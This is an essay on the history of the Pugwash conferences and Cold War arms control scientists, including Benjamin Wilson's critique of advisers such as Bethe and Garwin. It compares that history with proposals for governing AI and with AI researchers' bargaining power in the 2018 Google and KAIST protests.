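The conferences grew quickly after the informal gathering of 1957, and 175 people attended the 1962 conference in London. Working groups became a regular part of the programme in 1961, and in 1964 the committee added study groups on subjects such as European security and biological weapons. National groups continued the work between conferences and numbered more than thirty by 1972. Pugwash also gave rise to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, according to Kraft and Sachse. In this smaller forum, specialists from the two superpowers could meet without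 the other delegations.

### Producing ideas and building trust

Defenders of these meetings say they help in two ways. First, dialogue produces policy ideas or spreads them from one country to another. Scientists identify a technical obstacle to an agreement, work together to find a way around it, and take the result home. In 1967 Rotblat described Pugwash as an unofficial channel through which ideas could be "ventilated before they were taken up officially".

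In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting developed a proposal for checking compliance with a ban on underground nuclear tests. Such a ban was hard to monitor because explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, and the Soviet Union was reluctant to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. The scientists proposed a "black box", a sealed container of instruments that would record tremors without an inspector present. A government that refused inspectors might accept this instead. The group had an advantage over a purely American one because its Soviet members could point out early what Moscow would never allow.

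This mechanism works only if participants know the subject well and are free to discuss options their governments have not approved. Some also need access to officials afterwards, or the proposal will go no further than the conference report.

The other mechanism is trust. People who meet repeatedly learn what their counterparts can and cannot say in public, whether they keep confidences, and whether their private remarks turn out to be true. In a crisis they may then believe a message they would otherwise dismiss as a trick. Rotblat thought in 1958 that holding the meetings mattered as much as the subjects on the agenda. Participants can build trust without having new ideas or even agreeing, but the same people must keep coming back, be discreet, and put up with hearing an opponent defend an official position.

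Kraft and Sachse suggest that the founders of Pugwash were well placed to prepare agreements. Many were physicists of about the same age who had made their careers in the 1930s, and some had known one another before the war. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet chemist on the Continuing Committee.

The Pugwash organisers claimed that science was a common language and that scientists could set aside their national loyalties, at least during a discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, although useful ones that gave scientists a reason to attend and keep attending. In practice the delegates often argued along bloc lines. The 1959 conference in Baden, Austria, included heated sessions on the stalled test ban talks, and the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing soured the mood at the 1961 conference in Vermont.

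The scientists kept meeting after these quarrels, which suggests that they trusted each other to some extent. This did not mean their governments could trust each other, because a Soviet chemist might be entirely honest with Rotblat and still know little about what his own leaders were planning.

The two mechanisms can also require different guests. In a letter to Rotblat in May 1959, Rabinowitch wrote that Pugwash could ignore doubts about its respectability if it only wanted to rouse scientists and the public, but that a channel between governments needed the trust of the "establishments". He wanted to invite people such as a former director of British naval intelligence and a strategist from RAND, and thought the private meetings could do without outspoken figures such as Powell and the American chemist Linus Pauling. Officials would listen to Rabinowitch's preferred guests, but these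 guests were probably less likely to propose anything that officials had not already considered.

The committee moved some way toward Rabinowitch's view. By the early 1960s it had come to see Russell, Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. Russell and Pauling had signed the manifesto that led to the conferences.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

The scientists found it difficult to stay independent without a reliable income. Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences and lent his staff. Sachse (2020) recounts in *Patronage Impossible* that Eaton's assistant Betty Royon and her helpers processed nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference alone, working through the night so that participants could read the record the next morning. The committee organised the Baden conference without Eaton's staff, and Rotblat later blamed its limited success on poor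 organisation. The scientists met at Eaton's lodge again a month later.

Eaton's publicity was harder to accept. He attended almost every conference, gave interviews about it, and urged Americans to trust the Soviet Union. He also held other retreats at his lodge under the Pugwash name, and newspapers rarely distinguished these from the scientists' meetings. In a 1958 television interview, he said that American agencies spied on citizens more extensively than Hitler's police had. In May 1960, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev abandoned a summit with Eisenhower in Paris, then delayed his departure to chat with Eaton and his wife in front of the press. The Soviet Union awarded Eaton its Lenin Peace Prize that year.

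This embarrassed American scientists who hoped to be heard in Washington. But the committee also feared Eaton's influence with newspapers and officials, and in June 1960 it still wanted to avoid a formal break. The Americans changed their minds in September, when a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. Rabinowitch and the two other American members of the committee replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he could attend as a guest but could not pay for them.

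The organisers found it difficult to take Eaton's money and keep his opinions out of the news. Topchiev had thought a good press officer would solve the problem, and he reminded his colleagues that there would have been no meetings without Eaton. Most historians have since treated Eaton as naive. Zaidi is more sympathetic in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, arguing that Eaton was sincerely committed to peace and competed with the scientists for influence over the conferences.

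Eaton was also difficult to replace. When the committee raised money for Americans to travel to the third conference, in Austria, about a dozen donors gave $24,000, of which $10,000 came from Eaton. American funders were wary of any group that might appear left-wing. Rotblat described the budget as a "shoestring", and the committee saved on fares by meeting just before or after large scientific conferences in the same place.

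In the 1960s the science academy of the host country usually paid for the annual conference, which made Pugwash less dependent on one outspoken businessman. This funding was steadier than private charity, but it made Pugwash more dependent on institutions with ties to the state. In several countries the academy also handled relations between Pugwash scientists and the government.

### Western suspicion and Soviet control

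The British government at first regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings", and American officials were suspicious too. This suspicion helped delay the 1960 Moscow conference. The committee planned it for April but moved it to September because too few Americans with good government connections accepted. Several Americans then withdrew because a presidential election was approaching and they feared attacks at home for going to Moscow, so the committee postponed the conference again until after the election.

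The conference finally opened in late November. The timing was fortunate because Wiesner attended shortly before Kennedy appointed him, as did another future adviser, the economist Walt Rostow. Other senior American advisers, including Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi, came to later conferences. Western governments had begun to find Pugwash useful, which gave them a reason to interfere with it. The British Foreign Office supported the two conferences held in England in 1962, but according to Sachse it also tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they said.

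The Soviet government interfered more directly. It chose scientists it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Soviet members needed permission to attend committee meetings, and went with an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who worked for the KGB. The government wanted Pugwash to be a public movement that would support its disarmament campaigns.

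In the late 1950s, Eaton's office sent questionnaires to 35,000 scientists around the world. A fifth of those in Western countries replied, and most of those replying preferred small meetings on particular problems. In the Soviet Union 83% replied, and the overwhelming majority wanted large, open meetings to influence public opinion. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey, so the Soviet answers may reveal more about government policy than about individual scientists' views.

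Soviet control had limits. A scientist could speak frankly on a walk with a Western colleague he trusted. In September 1960 Topchiev accepted the private format and strict publicity rules that the Americans wanted, because otherwise Pugwash would not reach decision-makers in Washington.

State control of Soviet scientists also had an unexpected advantage, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista called the "paradox of state strength". Topchiev and Skobeltsyn belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, whereas Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in their own capitals. Western scientists had trouble reaching their governments although, unlike Soviet scientists, they could criticise them.

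Close supervision of delegates hindered the spread of ideas more than the passing of messages, since a supervised delegate could still carry a message and the recipient could be fairly sure of getting it. According to British Pugwash, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov recorded that he had privately turned against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in 1964. He did not say so in public until 1969.

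### What Pugwash and its admirers claim

British Pugwash says many people credit the conferences with laying the foundations of several major treaties. The table lists its main claims, and two about diplomacy in wartime or a crisis.

| Subject | What British Pugwash claims |
|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The "black box" meeting of 1962 and the discussions that followed influenced the treaty. |
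| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A working group reviewed the American and Soviet drafts in 1967 and suggested how to make them more acceptable. |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The negotiations benefited from the long involvement of Pugwash participants. |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The treaty resulted from cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and the chairman of a UN committee. |
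| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Workshops that began in 1959 brought experts and negotiators together and helped lay the framework. |
| Treaties on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and conventional forces in Europe (1990) | A study group encouraged changes in force levels that prepared the way. |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | American and Soviet participants gave their governments an unofficial channel. |
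| Vietnam War | A meeting in 1967 prepared a secret channel to the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh through French participants. |

These are an organisation's claims about its own record, and some are much stronger than others. For example, a working group can review a draft treaty without changing it. Historians still dispute how much Pugwash contributed to the test ban and the ABM Treaty. The archives often do not help, because the organisers preferred to conduct sensitive business in person or by telephone and put little on paper.

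Kraft and Sachse prefer not to judge Pugwash by its influence on policy alone, and they suggest that its longevity is one sign that it was useful. Longevity is weak evidence of political effect, since a conference can last for decades because its attendees find it worthwhile. Kraft and colleagues give more weight to the opinions of politicians, including Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, who acknowledged Pugwash's work. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

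The best-known recognition came in 1995, when the Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995) divided the Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash for their efforts to make nuclear weapons less important in world affairs and eventually to abolish them. The committee did not mention any treaty in its citation, and it could have honoured these efforts even if their results were modest. Maurice Wilkins, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, praised Pugwash in The Independent that year as one of the few channels between the Russians and the West. His claim is easier to defend than most claims in the table, because Pugwash could have been such a channel even if the messages it carried changed nothing.

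### The proposal for an AI Pugwash

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (July 2023), Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement to deal with artificial intelligence. Slaughter ran the think tank New America and had been director of policy planning at the US State Department. Chehadé had been chief executive of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. They acknowledged that AI offers as much promise as danger and that its destructive power was still more theoretical than real, but thought that, like nuclear weapons, it threatened humanity's existence.

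They wanted leading scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to take part, with governments, universities, companies and civic groups as partners. The participants would seek broad agreement on a framework for governing AI, and could build on principles that the European Union, UNESCO and others had already published. Most of the work would be connecting the people involved, agreeing on the necessary measures and making sure that many countries carried them out.

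Slaughter and Chehadé took four tasks from a paper by AI scholars and company experts and proposed different institutions for them. To make AI safe, one network would collect evidence of harm, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gathers climate research. The network could not act quickly on this evidence, so they also wanted an international body with the power to make and carry out decisions, comparable to an effective UN Security Council. To spread the benefits of AI, regional centres would turn new ideas into practice. To harmonise regulation, they favoured a loose set of self-governing networks like those that run the internet. The fourth task was to manage geopolitical risks.

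Chehadé returned to the theme in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), arguing that scientists should do for AI what they had done for nuclear energy, the internet and DNA research. In July 2026 Pugwash itself helped organise the *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

The 2023 plan differs greatly from the original. Rotblat's committee chose a fairly small group, mostly natural scientists, and asked them to talk in private as individuals. Slaughter and Chehadé wanted a much wider range of participants and expected them to help build institutions. Wider participation could make the results more legitimate, since AI affects many people without technical training. But frank conversation becomes harder as more organisations take part, particularly if some of them have positions to defend. Slaughter and Chehadé did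 not discuss who would issue the invitations or whether the meetings would be confidential, two questions the founders of Pugwash had considered essential.

Their internet model also has a weakness. They pointed out that in 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's ".ru" addresses from the internet's master directory, which suggests that a technical body can withstand political pressure. But nearly every country benefits from a directory that works everywhere, whereas a limit on AI might require a government or a company to give up something that a rival could keep. Negotiators would face the problem of mutual restraint that Schelling described for nuclear weapons. Slaughter and Chehadé proposed no particular network for managing geopolitical risks, the task closest to what Russell and Rotblat had in mind when they brought American and Soviet scientists together.

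## The view that arms control scientists served the institutions they advised

In *Strange Stability* (Wilson 2025), Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian of science who first trained as a physicist, argues that the American founders of arms control belonged to the military research system they claimed to restrain, and that their ideas helped it grow. Adler credited American specialists with persuading their government to limit missile defence, and admirers of Pugwash credit scientists with preparing agreements between the blocs. Both accounts assume that the scientists had some independence from the weapons programmes they were judging, but Wilson thinks they had very little.

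### Wilson's case against the advisers

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that both parts of the usual account of arms control scientists are wrong or at least incomplete. The first part is that the logic of nuclear weapons led independent scientists to the idea of strategic stability. The second is that they used this idea to hold back the military-industrial complex, Eisenhower's term for the alliance of the armed forces and the companies that supply them.

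Wilson argues, according to Publishers Weekly's favourable review, *Strange Stability* (2025), that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public also developed weapons for private companies and federal projects, so they had a financial reason to keep the arms race going. He calls them "R&D elites". He is concerned with consulting work and contracts that the public seldom heard of, whereas everyone knew about the money the Pugwash committee had argued over with Cyrus Eaton.

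Wilson also disputes where the theory came from. American strategists were discussing how to protect their retaliatory weapons before they began to talk about stability, so they cannot have derived the policy from the theory. According to *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War*, an interview with Wilson on the podcast Skipped History, he thinks strategists borrowed "stability" from other fields and attached it to weapons that the military and its suppliers already wanted. This contradicts Adler, who holds that the ideas came first and the government then selected among them. The order of events doesn't settle the matter, though, because a theory can be correct and useful even if it comes after the practice, as the theory of heat was when it followed the steam engine.

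Wilson's stronger evidence is that strategists applied the concept inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. But inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a theory that gives different answers in different circumstances. Schelling, for example, said openly that a satellite could make war less likely one year and more likely the next. Strategists can still use such a flexible concept honestly if they say beforehand which facts would change their minds, but they are using it as an excuse if they decide only after they know which weapon their sponsor wants.

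In Wilson's account, the advisers always called for more research and development to make better weapons. J. Nathan Matias, who founded the technology research group CAT Lab, reports in an August 2026 essay about the book that Wilson calls this the "doctrine of development without deployment". The essay, *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), takes its title from the book and describes a system in which experts gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons makers in private.

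The doctrine was attractive because a scientist could oppose a weapon without threatening the laboratories. Suppose a physicist testifies that a missile defence will fail because its radar cannot tell warheads from decoys. That is a reason not to build the system this year, but also a reason to pay for a better radar. An objection that the country should not have such a defence at all gives the laboratories nothing to work on. Publishers Weekly describes the advisers' criticism as mostly about whether weapons would work.

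Disarmament would have threatened the laboratories directly. Wilson says arms controllers spent a huge amount of energy arguing that nobody could verify disarmament and that the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. Some were openly hostile. In 1974 one told a student protester that looking for ways to kill people did not have to harm society.

Wilson remarks that the case against disarmament was very convenient for the organisations these scientists represented. That does not weaken Schelling's point about rearmament. But if nearly all the well-funded experts worked on making deterrence safer, few people with comparable resources were trying to find out whether the obstacles to disarmament could be overcome. In 1945 Franck and his colleagues had thought inspectors might account for every pound of uranium, but governments relying on the later advisers would have heard mainly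 why such schemes fail.

### Bethe, Garwin and the Scientific American article

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin are Wilson's most disputed example. Bethe had won a Nobel Prize for explaining how the sun produces energy and had led a presidential panel on nuclear testing. Garwin recalled in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* that his design work in 1951 led to the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb the following year. He also spent 41 years at IBM. Both men sat on President's Science Advisory Committee panels that examined missile defence.

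In March 1968, six months after McNamara announced the light ABM system called Sentinel, Bethe and Garwin published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. The article explained to general readers how an attacker could defeat such a defence, and it made them the best-known scientific opponents of the Pentagon's plans.

Wilson used the physicists' letters to reconstruct how the article came about. As Matias retells it, they submitted a draft supporting the weapon, and the magazine's staff turned it into an article opposing it through what Wilson calls "assertive hand-holding". Wilson concedes that it is hard to say why the physicists accepted the changes, but concludes that they "seem to have calculated" that they could become public opponents of the Pentagon and remain insiders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published Wilson's article on the case that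 January, summarised him as claiming that the two men kept doing private work on behalf of the policy they criticised.

If the account of the draft is right, Bethe and Garwin first wrote a version more favourable to missile defence, which undermines the usual reading of the published article as two experts' verdict on the subject. According to Matias, later scientists who wanted to be independent critics took Bethe and Garwin as a model without knowing that the two had contracts with weapons makers.

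The technical arguments make the physicists' position less contradictory than it sounds. Sentinel relied on two interceptors, Spartan and Sprint. Spartan was supposed to protect a wide area by destroying warheads above the atmosphere, but in space a light decoy travels just as a heavy warhead does, and the radar may not be able to tell them apart. Sprint was designed to intercept warheads after the atmosphere had slowed the decoys, which left time to protect only a small area. This made it more suitable for missile silos than for cities, because a missile force can lose many silos and still retaliate, while a single warhead can destroy a city.

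Bethe took this position publicly in Senate testimony in early 1969. According to Time's *The ABM*, he called Sentinel's components "well designed", accepted the use of Sprint to defend missile sites and criticised the role of Spartan. Schelling had made the same distinction between defending missiles and defending cities. An adviser who believed in strategic stability could therefore help to develop interceptors and oppose a nationwide defence without deceiving anyone. But this distinction does not explain a draft in favour of Sentinel, which was meant to protect the population against a small Chinese attack.

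### The replies to Wilson

Four people answered Wilson in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the headlines listed on the Bulletin's *Hans Bethe* page, Garwin's son Tom called the article a "false and incoherent vilification", and the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had worked with the two men it criticized, called it an attack on their integrity. Herbert Lin, who writes on security policy, replied that facts and physics still matter.

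The historian Barton Bernstein went through the documents. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, accused Wilson of writing more like a litigator than a historian, and his objections concern particular passages:

| Wilson's evidence | Bernstein's objection |
|---|---|
| In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee found "valid arguments" when it considered Nike-Zeus, an early interceptor. | The committee wrote that there "may be" valid arguments. |
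| In the same year Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defence. | The letter is ambiguous, and Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. |
| In 1965 an advisory panel recommended designing and evaluating a missile defence system. | The panel's report warned near the start that deployment might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". |
| In 1968 the two physicists calculated that they could oppose the Pentagon and stay insiders. | Wilson gives no evidence of a calculation and may only be inferring one. |

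The first two objections are fair but minor. Saying that there may be good arguments is still not rejecting the system, and the government would have kept spending money on missile defence even after a cut. The third objection matters more. Bernstein suggests that the eleven panel members disagreed and compromised, giving supporters of missile defence continued research when they wanted deployment. This is a plausible reading of a committee report, but such a compromise is also exactly development without deployment. The two historians therefore disagree less about what the panel recommended than about why.

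Bernstein's best evidence is a three-page letter that Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969, opposing Safeguard, Nixon's replacement for Sentinel. Garwin attacked the system's cost and effectiveness and argued that American missiles did not need defending at that time. He also wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard", and called on other scientists and engineers to speak out. Wilson mentioned the letter only briefly. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that Garwin hid his work on missile defence, but he sent it sixteen months after the article, so it cannot show what the magazine's readers knew in 1968.

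Bernstein also noticed that *Scientific American* had advertised the article with a stronger claim than Bethe and Garwin made in it. The magazine said the article described ways to "nullify the effectiveness" of Sentinel and any other system yet imagined. Bethe and Garwin wrote about reducing a system's effectiveness, which left room for a limited defence. Wilson and Bernstein could both be right. An editor may have made two moderate critics sound more opposed than they were, and the public may then have taken the magazine's version as their view.

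The evidence of financial ties differs for Bethe and Garwin. Bernstein accepts that Bethe had a financial involvement in defence contracting, but objects to Wilson's assumption that this shaped Bethe's views. He doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Garwin's employer, IBM, sold computers to the military, but his salary there was a much weaker tie than a fee from a missile builder would have been.

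Other scholars cannot easily check Wilson's most important claims. The government has closed Bethe's papers, including six documents that Wilson cites, to researchers on national security grounds. Bernstein asked Wilson to put his copies online. Until somebody publishes the draft, the account of how *Scientific American* changed it rests on Wilson's reading.

The book also has strong supporters. In an endorsement on Allstora's page for *Strange Stability*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, called the book perhaps the first truly historical account of liberal defence scientists in the arms race. This shows that a specialist found the argument persuasive, but it is weak evidence of how most historians will judge it, because publishers choose endorsements to sell books.

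### What a financial tie can show

A contract with a missile company doesn't show that a physicist's calculations are wrong or that the physicist is insincere. Whether decoys confuse a radar doesn't depend on who pays for the calculations. Bernstein asks why Wilson does not consider that Bethe's shifting positions came from honest analysis of difficult questions, and no document he discusses rules that out.

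But Wilson's argument doesn't depend on either claim. He told the Gazette that the scientists served forces they claimed to oppose, "sometimes without realizing they were doing it". An institution that chooses its advisers can get advice useful to it even if they are all honest. A scientist who thought the country should close its weapons laboratories would probably not have been invited onto a panel about improving interceptors. Even the Pugwash committee, which had no weapons to sell, came to regard Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome once it wanted to be heard in Washington.

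This version of the argument is more believable than a story about corruption, but it is harder to test because Wilson could count an adviser who supports a weapon as serving the military and one who opposes it as "performing opposition", the title of one of his chapters. His claim about research and development is easier to check, because an adviser who opposed development itself would be a counterexample.

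Scientists opposed the institutions they advised in several cases. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Bethe also advised against a crash programme to build it (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005, *In Memoriam*). Eisenhower's science advisers favoured a test ban, partly to preserve the American lead, although it would have ended one of the weapons laboratories' main activities. Under Nixon, Garwin publicly opposed the development of a supersonic airliner and the deployment of missile defence (*Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, Peace Magazine). Nixon abolished the advisory apparatus soon afterwards, which he would have had little reason to do if it had simply served his policies.

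"Always" is therefore too strong. Wilson's pattern fits the missile defence panels of the 1960s much better than the debates about the hydrogen bomb or the test ban. The advisers could oppose what their patrons wanted, and sometimes suffered for doing so. In *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025) called Garwin "relentlessly candid" with the officials he advised. They were his friends and colleagues, but his letter to the Senate supports their description.

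Advisers could also serve an institution by keeping quiet. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, has a chapter on how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about how well Sentinel and Safeguard would work. An official could tell Congress that eminent scientists had studied a system and let Congress assume they approved of it. The scientists could correct this only by breaking confidence, which might lose them their access. Von Hippel later became one of Wilson's sharpest critics, but this problem supports part of Wilson's case because it arises even when the private advice is excellent and no adviser has a contract to protect.

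### "Safety" and "alignment" as the new "stability"

Wilson says little about AI. When the Harvard Gazette asked how things had changed since the Cold War, he said the traditional military complex probably still influences policy, but he suspected Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. He called this a hunch. He added that the earlier arrangements had been secret, so it might take a future historian to understand the present ones.

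While reading the book, Matias listed themes that could apply to technology policy in 2026, including technologists who say that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and scientists who keep quiet about their investments in the industry. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend) may work as "stability" did. If companies can define these words, they can steer public debate and government policy. He wonders whether well-funded people who warn of AI catastrophe are trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex, with its secure jobs.

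He also borrows from a review of Wilson's book by Michael Axel, a US Navy commander, who argued that experts became unusually powerful because nuclear weapons are rarely used and policymakers had to depend on the experts' speculation about them. Matias thinks warnings about future AI give experts the same advantage by drawing attention away from harm that people can already observe. He would rather pay auditors and academics outside the industry to examine the systems now in use. He admits that this is also a financial argument, since people like him would get some of the jobs.

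AI safety researchers can accept much of this and still defend their work. They might first argue that a warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits from it. Nuclear war was a real danger while experts were making careers out of studying it, and a government that ignored every speculative forecast would have had no basis for preparing for it. Anyone rejecting a claim about AI has to examine the evidence for it, and the claimant's income is at most a reason to examine that evidence more closely.

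AI researchers could add that they can test more of their ideas than the nuclear strategists could. A researcher can give an AI system a task, watch whether it follows instructions, and let somebody with no stake in the result repeat the experiment. This answers Axel's point for behaviour in existing systems, but it is a weaker answer for predictions about much more capable systems, where experts still have to extrapolate and Matias's suspicion has more force.

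AI safety researchers will find it harder to dismiss the parallel with development without deployment. A researcher may say that a model is too dangerous to release and that the company must therefore study it further, or build a stronger one to learn how to control it. The conclusion may be correct, but a company that wanted to keep building would welcome it whether or not it was. Researchers could reduce the suspicion by saying in advance which test results would lead them to recommend that development stop, and by letting outsiders judge whether those results have occurred. They could then invoke "safety" against their employer's interests, as arms controllers sometimes did with "stability" when the institutions they advised wanted something else, for example to oppose a nationwide missile defence that the Army wanted.

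### Szilard, Ellsberg and mistaken races

Experts can also do harm without a contractor behind them. Belfield, who in 2020 had judged the AI community capable of influencing governments, warned of this in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* The essay describes two occasions when well-meaning experts, believing that a totalitarian enemy was about to get ahead, helped their own country speed up.

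The first was the atomic bomb. In 1939 Szilard, fearing that Germany would build one, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter alerting President Roosevelt. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial programme to produce a bomb, so the United States had almost no competition for the last three years of the war. Most of the scientists kept working after Germany's failure became clear, and Rotblat was exceptional in leaving.

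Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake almost twenty years later. He was an analyst at RAND, where he and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union was rapidly building long-range missiles and might soon be able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack. They worked urgently to close this "missile gap". In 1961 new intelligence showed the Soviet Union had only four such missiles ready to fire. The United States was well ahead, and its build-up gave Soviet leaders a reason to start the arms race that Ellsberg thought had already begun.

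Belfield advised people working on AI to find out whether a rival is really racing before they help their own side go faster. Secrecy is dangerous because it stops experts from noticing that they are wrong about this. He also urged experts not to give up their power too easily, since the nuclear scientists lost most of their say over the bomb once the government had what it needed from them.

The advice is easier to follow in hindsight. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and if Szilard had waited for proof of a weapons programme, he would have risked Hitler getting the bomb first. His letter was a reasonable precaution. The criticism applies better to the later years, when the Allies could have learned more about the German effort and the scientists could have asked whether they were still in a race with Germany.

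Talking to the other side does not always correct the mistake either. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg visited his former teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 and spoke to him about atomic weapons. The conversation convinced Bohr that Germany was working hard to build them.

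## The view that AI researchers' power lies in their labour

Some writers think AI researchers influence events mainly because their employers need them. An employee who is hard to replace can refuse to do the work, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone, and Wilson's history suggests that institutions can choose advisers whose views suit them. Belfield's 2020 study of the AI community opens with advice from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, who told researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply and "researchers individually have a lot of power".

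The nuclear scientists had less power through their labour than AI researchers do. The Manhattan Project continued after Rotblat left, and a physicist who disliked the government's plans for the bomb had no competing employer to join. An AI researcher who leaves one company can usually find similar work at another.

### Exit, voice and bargaining power

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation goes wrong. "Exit" means leaving, as an employee does by resigning. "Voice" means staying and trying to change things, for instance through a complaint, a petition or a strike. Management has more reason to listen to people who could easily leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go.

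Belfield measured employees' strength by their bargaining power, meaning their ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree and to withstand the harm they suffer themselves. A strike can cost a company a great deal and still fail if the company can wait longer than the strikers can go without pay. Belfield took five factors that affect bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, and judged that four of the five favoured AI workers.

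1. **The product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot build up a stock to sell during a strike. Google also depends on the public's goodwill more than a company like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients.
2. **The structure of bargaining.** This favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.
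3. **The technology of production.** AI companies relied on highly skilled people and could not keep going with a skeleton staff.
4. **General economic conditions.** Companies wanted more specialists than they could find. In 2018 some with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.
5. **Commitment to collective action.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

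Belfield was least sure about the supply of specialists. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, so researchers did not agree on whom to count. Universities were training more specialists, and he expected this to weaken their position unless demand grew as quickly.

### Three vetoes over military AI

Belfield also treated AI workers as "veto players", the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for people or groups whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In 2020 few prominent American AI organisations were developing autonomous weapons for the government. For that to change, the government had to ask for the work, managers had to accept it and employees had to do it. Belfield thought the government and the managers had believed they were negotiating only with each other, and that the employees' protests surprised them.

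According to Tsebelis, change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as their aims diverge, and as each player becomes more internally united. Belfield found only three players, but their aims were far apart. He was less certain that employees would stay united, because some were willing to do military work.

The analysis fits AI workers as a whole better than the staff of any one company. Google's employees can deny the government Google's help, but they can't block the government's plans if another company can do the same work. Refusing to work can also only stop changes, such as a new weapons project, and can't make anyone adopt a new rule.

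### What the protests of 2018 won

Belfield's main evidence came from 2018. In April that year, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), where they feared a research centre was developing autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. Most of them did not work at KAIST, so they could not strike. Instead they refused to collaborate with any part of the institute, which depended on foreign colleagues for joint research and its reputation.

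The larger protests took place at Google, and many of the participants were not AI researchers. In March 2018 employees learned of the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 signed an open letter against it in April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the eventual number of signatures at roughly 4,000. Several people resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that workers elsewhere in the industry started a petition directed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. In August another open letter opposed Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. In November 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

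| Protest | What the protesters wanted | What management conceded |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST boycott | An assurance that the institute would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | KAIST quickly gave the assurance, and said it had no intention of developing them |
| Project Maven letter | An end to the contract, and a promise never to build technology for war | Google did not renew the contract. It promised not to build AI weapons, but kept the right to do other military work |
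| Project Dragonfly letters | More openness and a say in ethical decisions, then an end to the project | Nothing at first. In July 2019 Google told a Senate committee that it had ended the project |
| Google walkout | Several reforms, including an end to forced arbitration and a seat for employees on the board | Google ended forced arbitration for full-time staff, but gave employees no seat |

(Forced arbitration obliges employees to settle complaints privately instead of going to court.)

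Maven is the strongest case, because Google gave up a contract it had wanted to keep, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so employee pressure was only part of the reason.

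The other victories are harder to attribute. KAIST gave up little if it had never planned to build the weapons. Dragonfly had powerful opponents outside Google, including US Vice President Mike Pence, who publicly told the company to stop. Employees at several companies also wrote letters that year opposing contracts with US immigration agencies, with much less success.

Two Google employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter warned that people organising against the latest dubious project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". They compared this organising to whack-a-mole, since management could always start another project.

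### The end of Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both prohibitions in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed a separate pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement.

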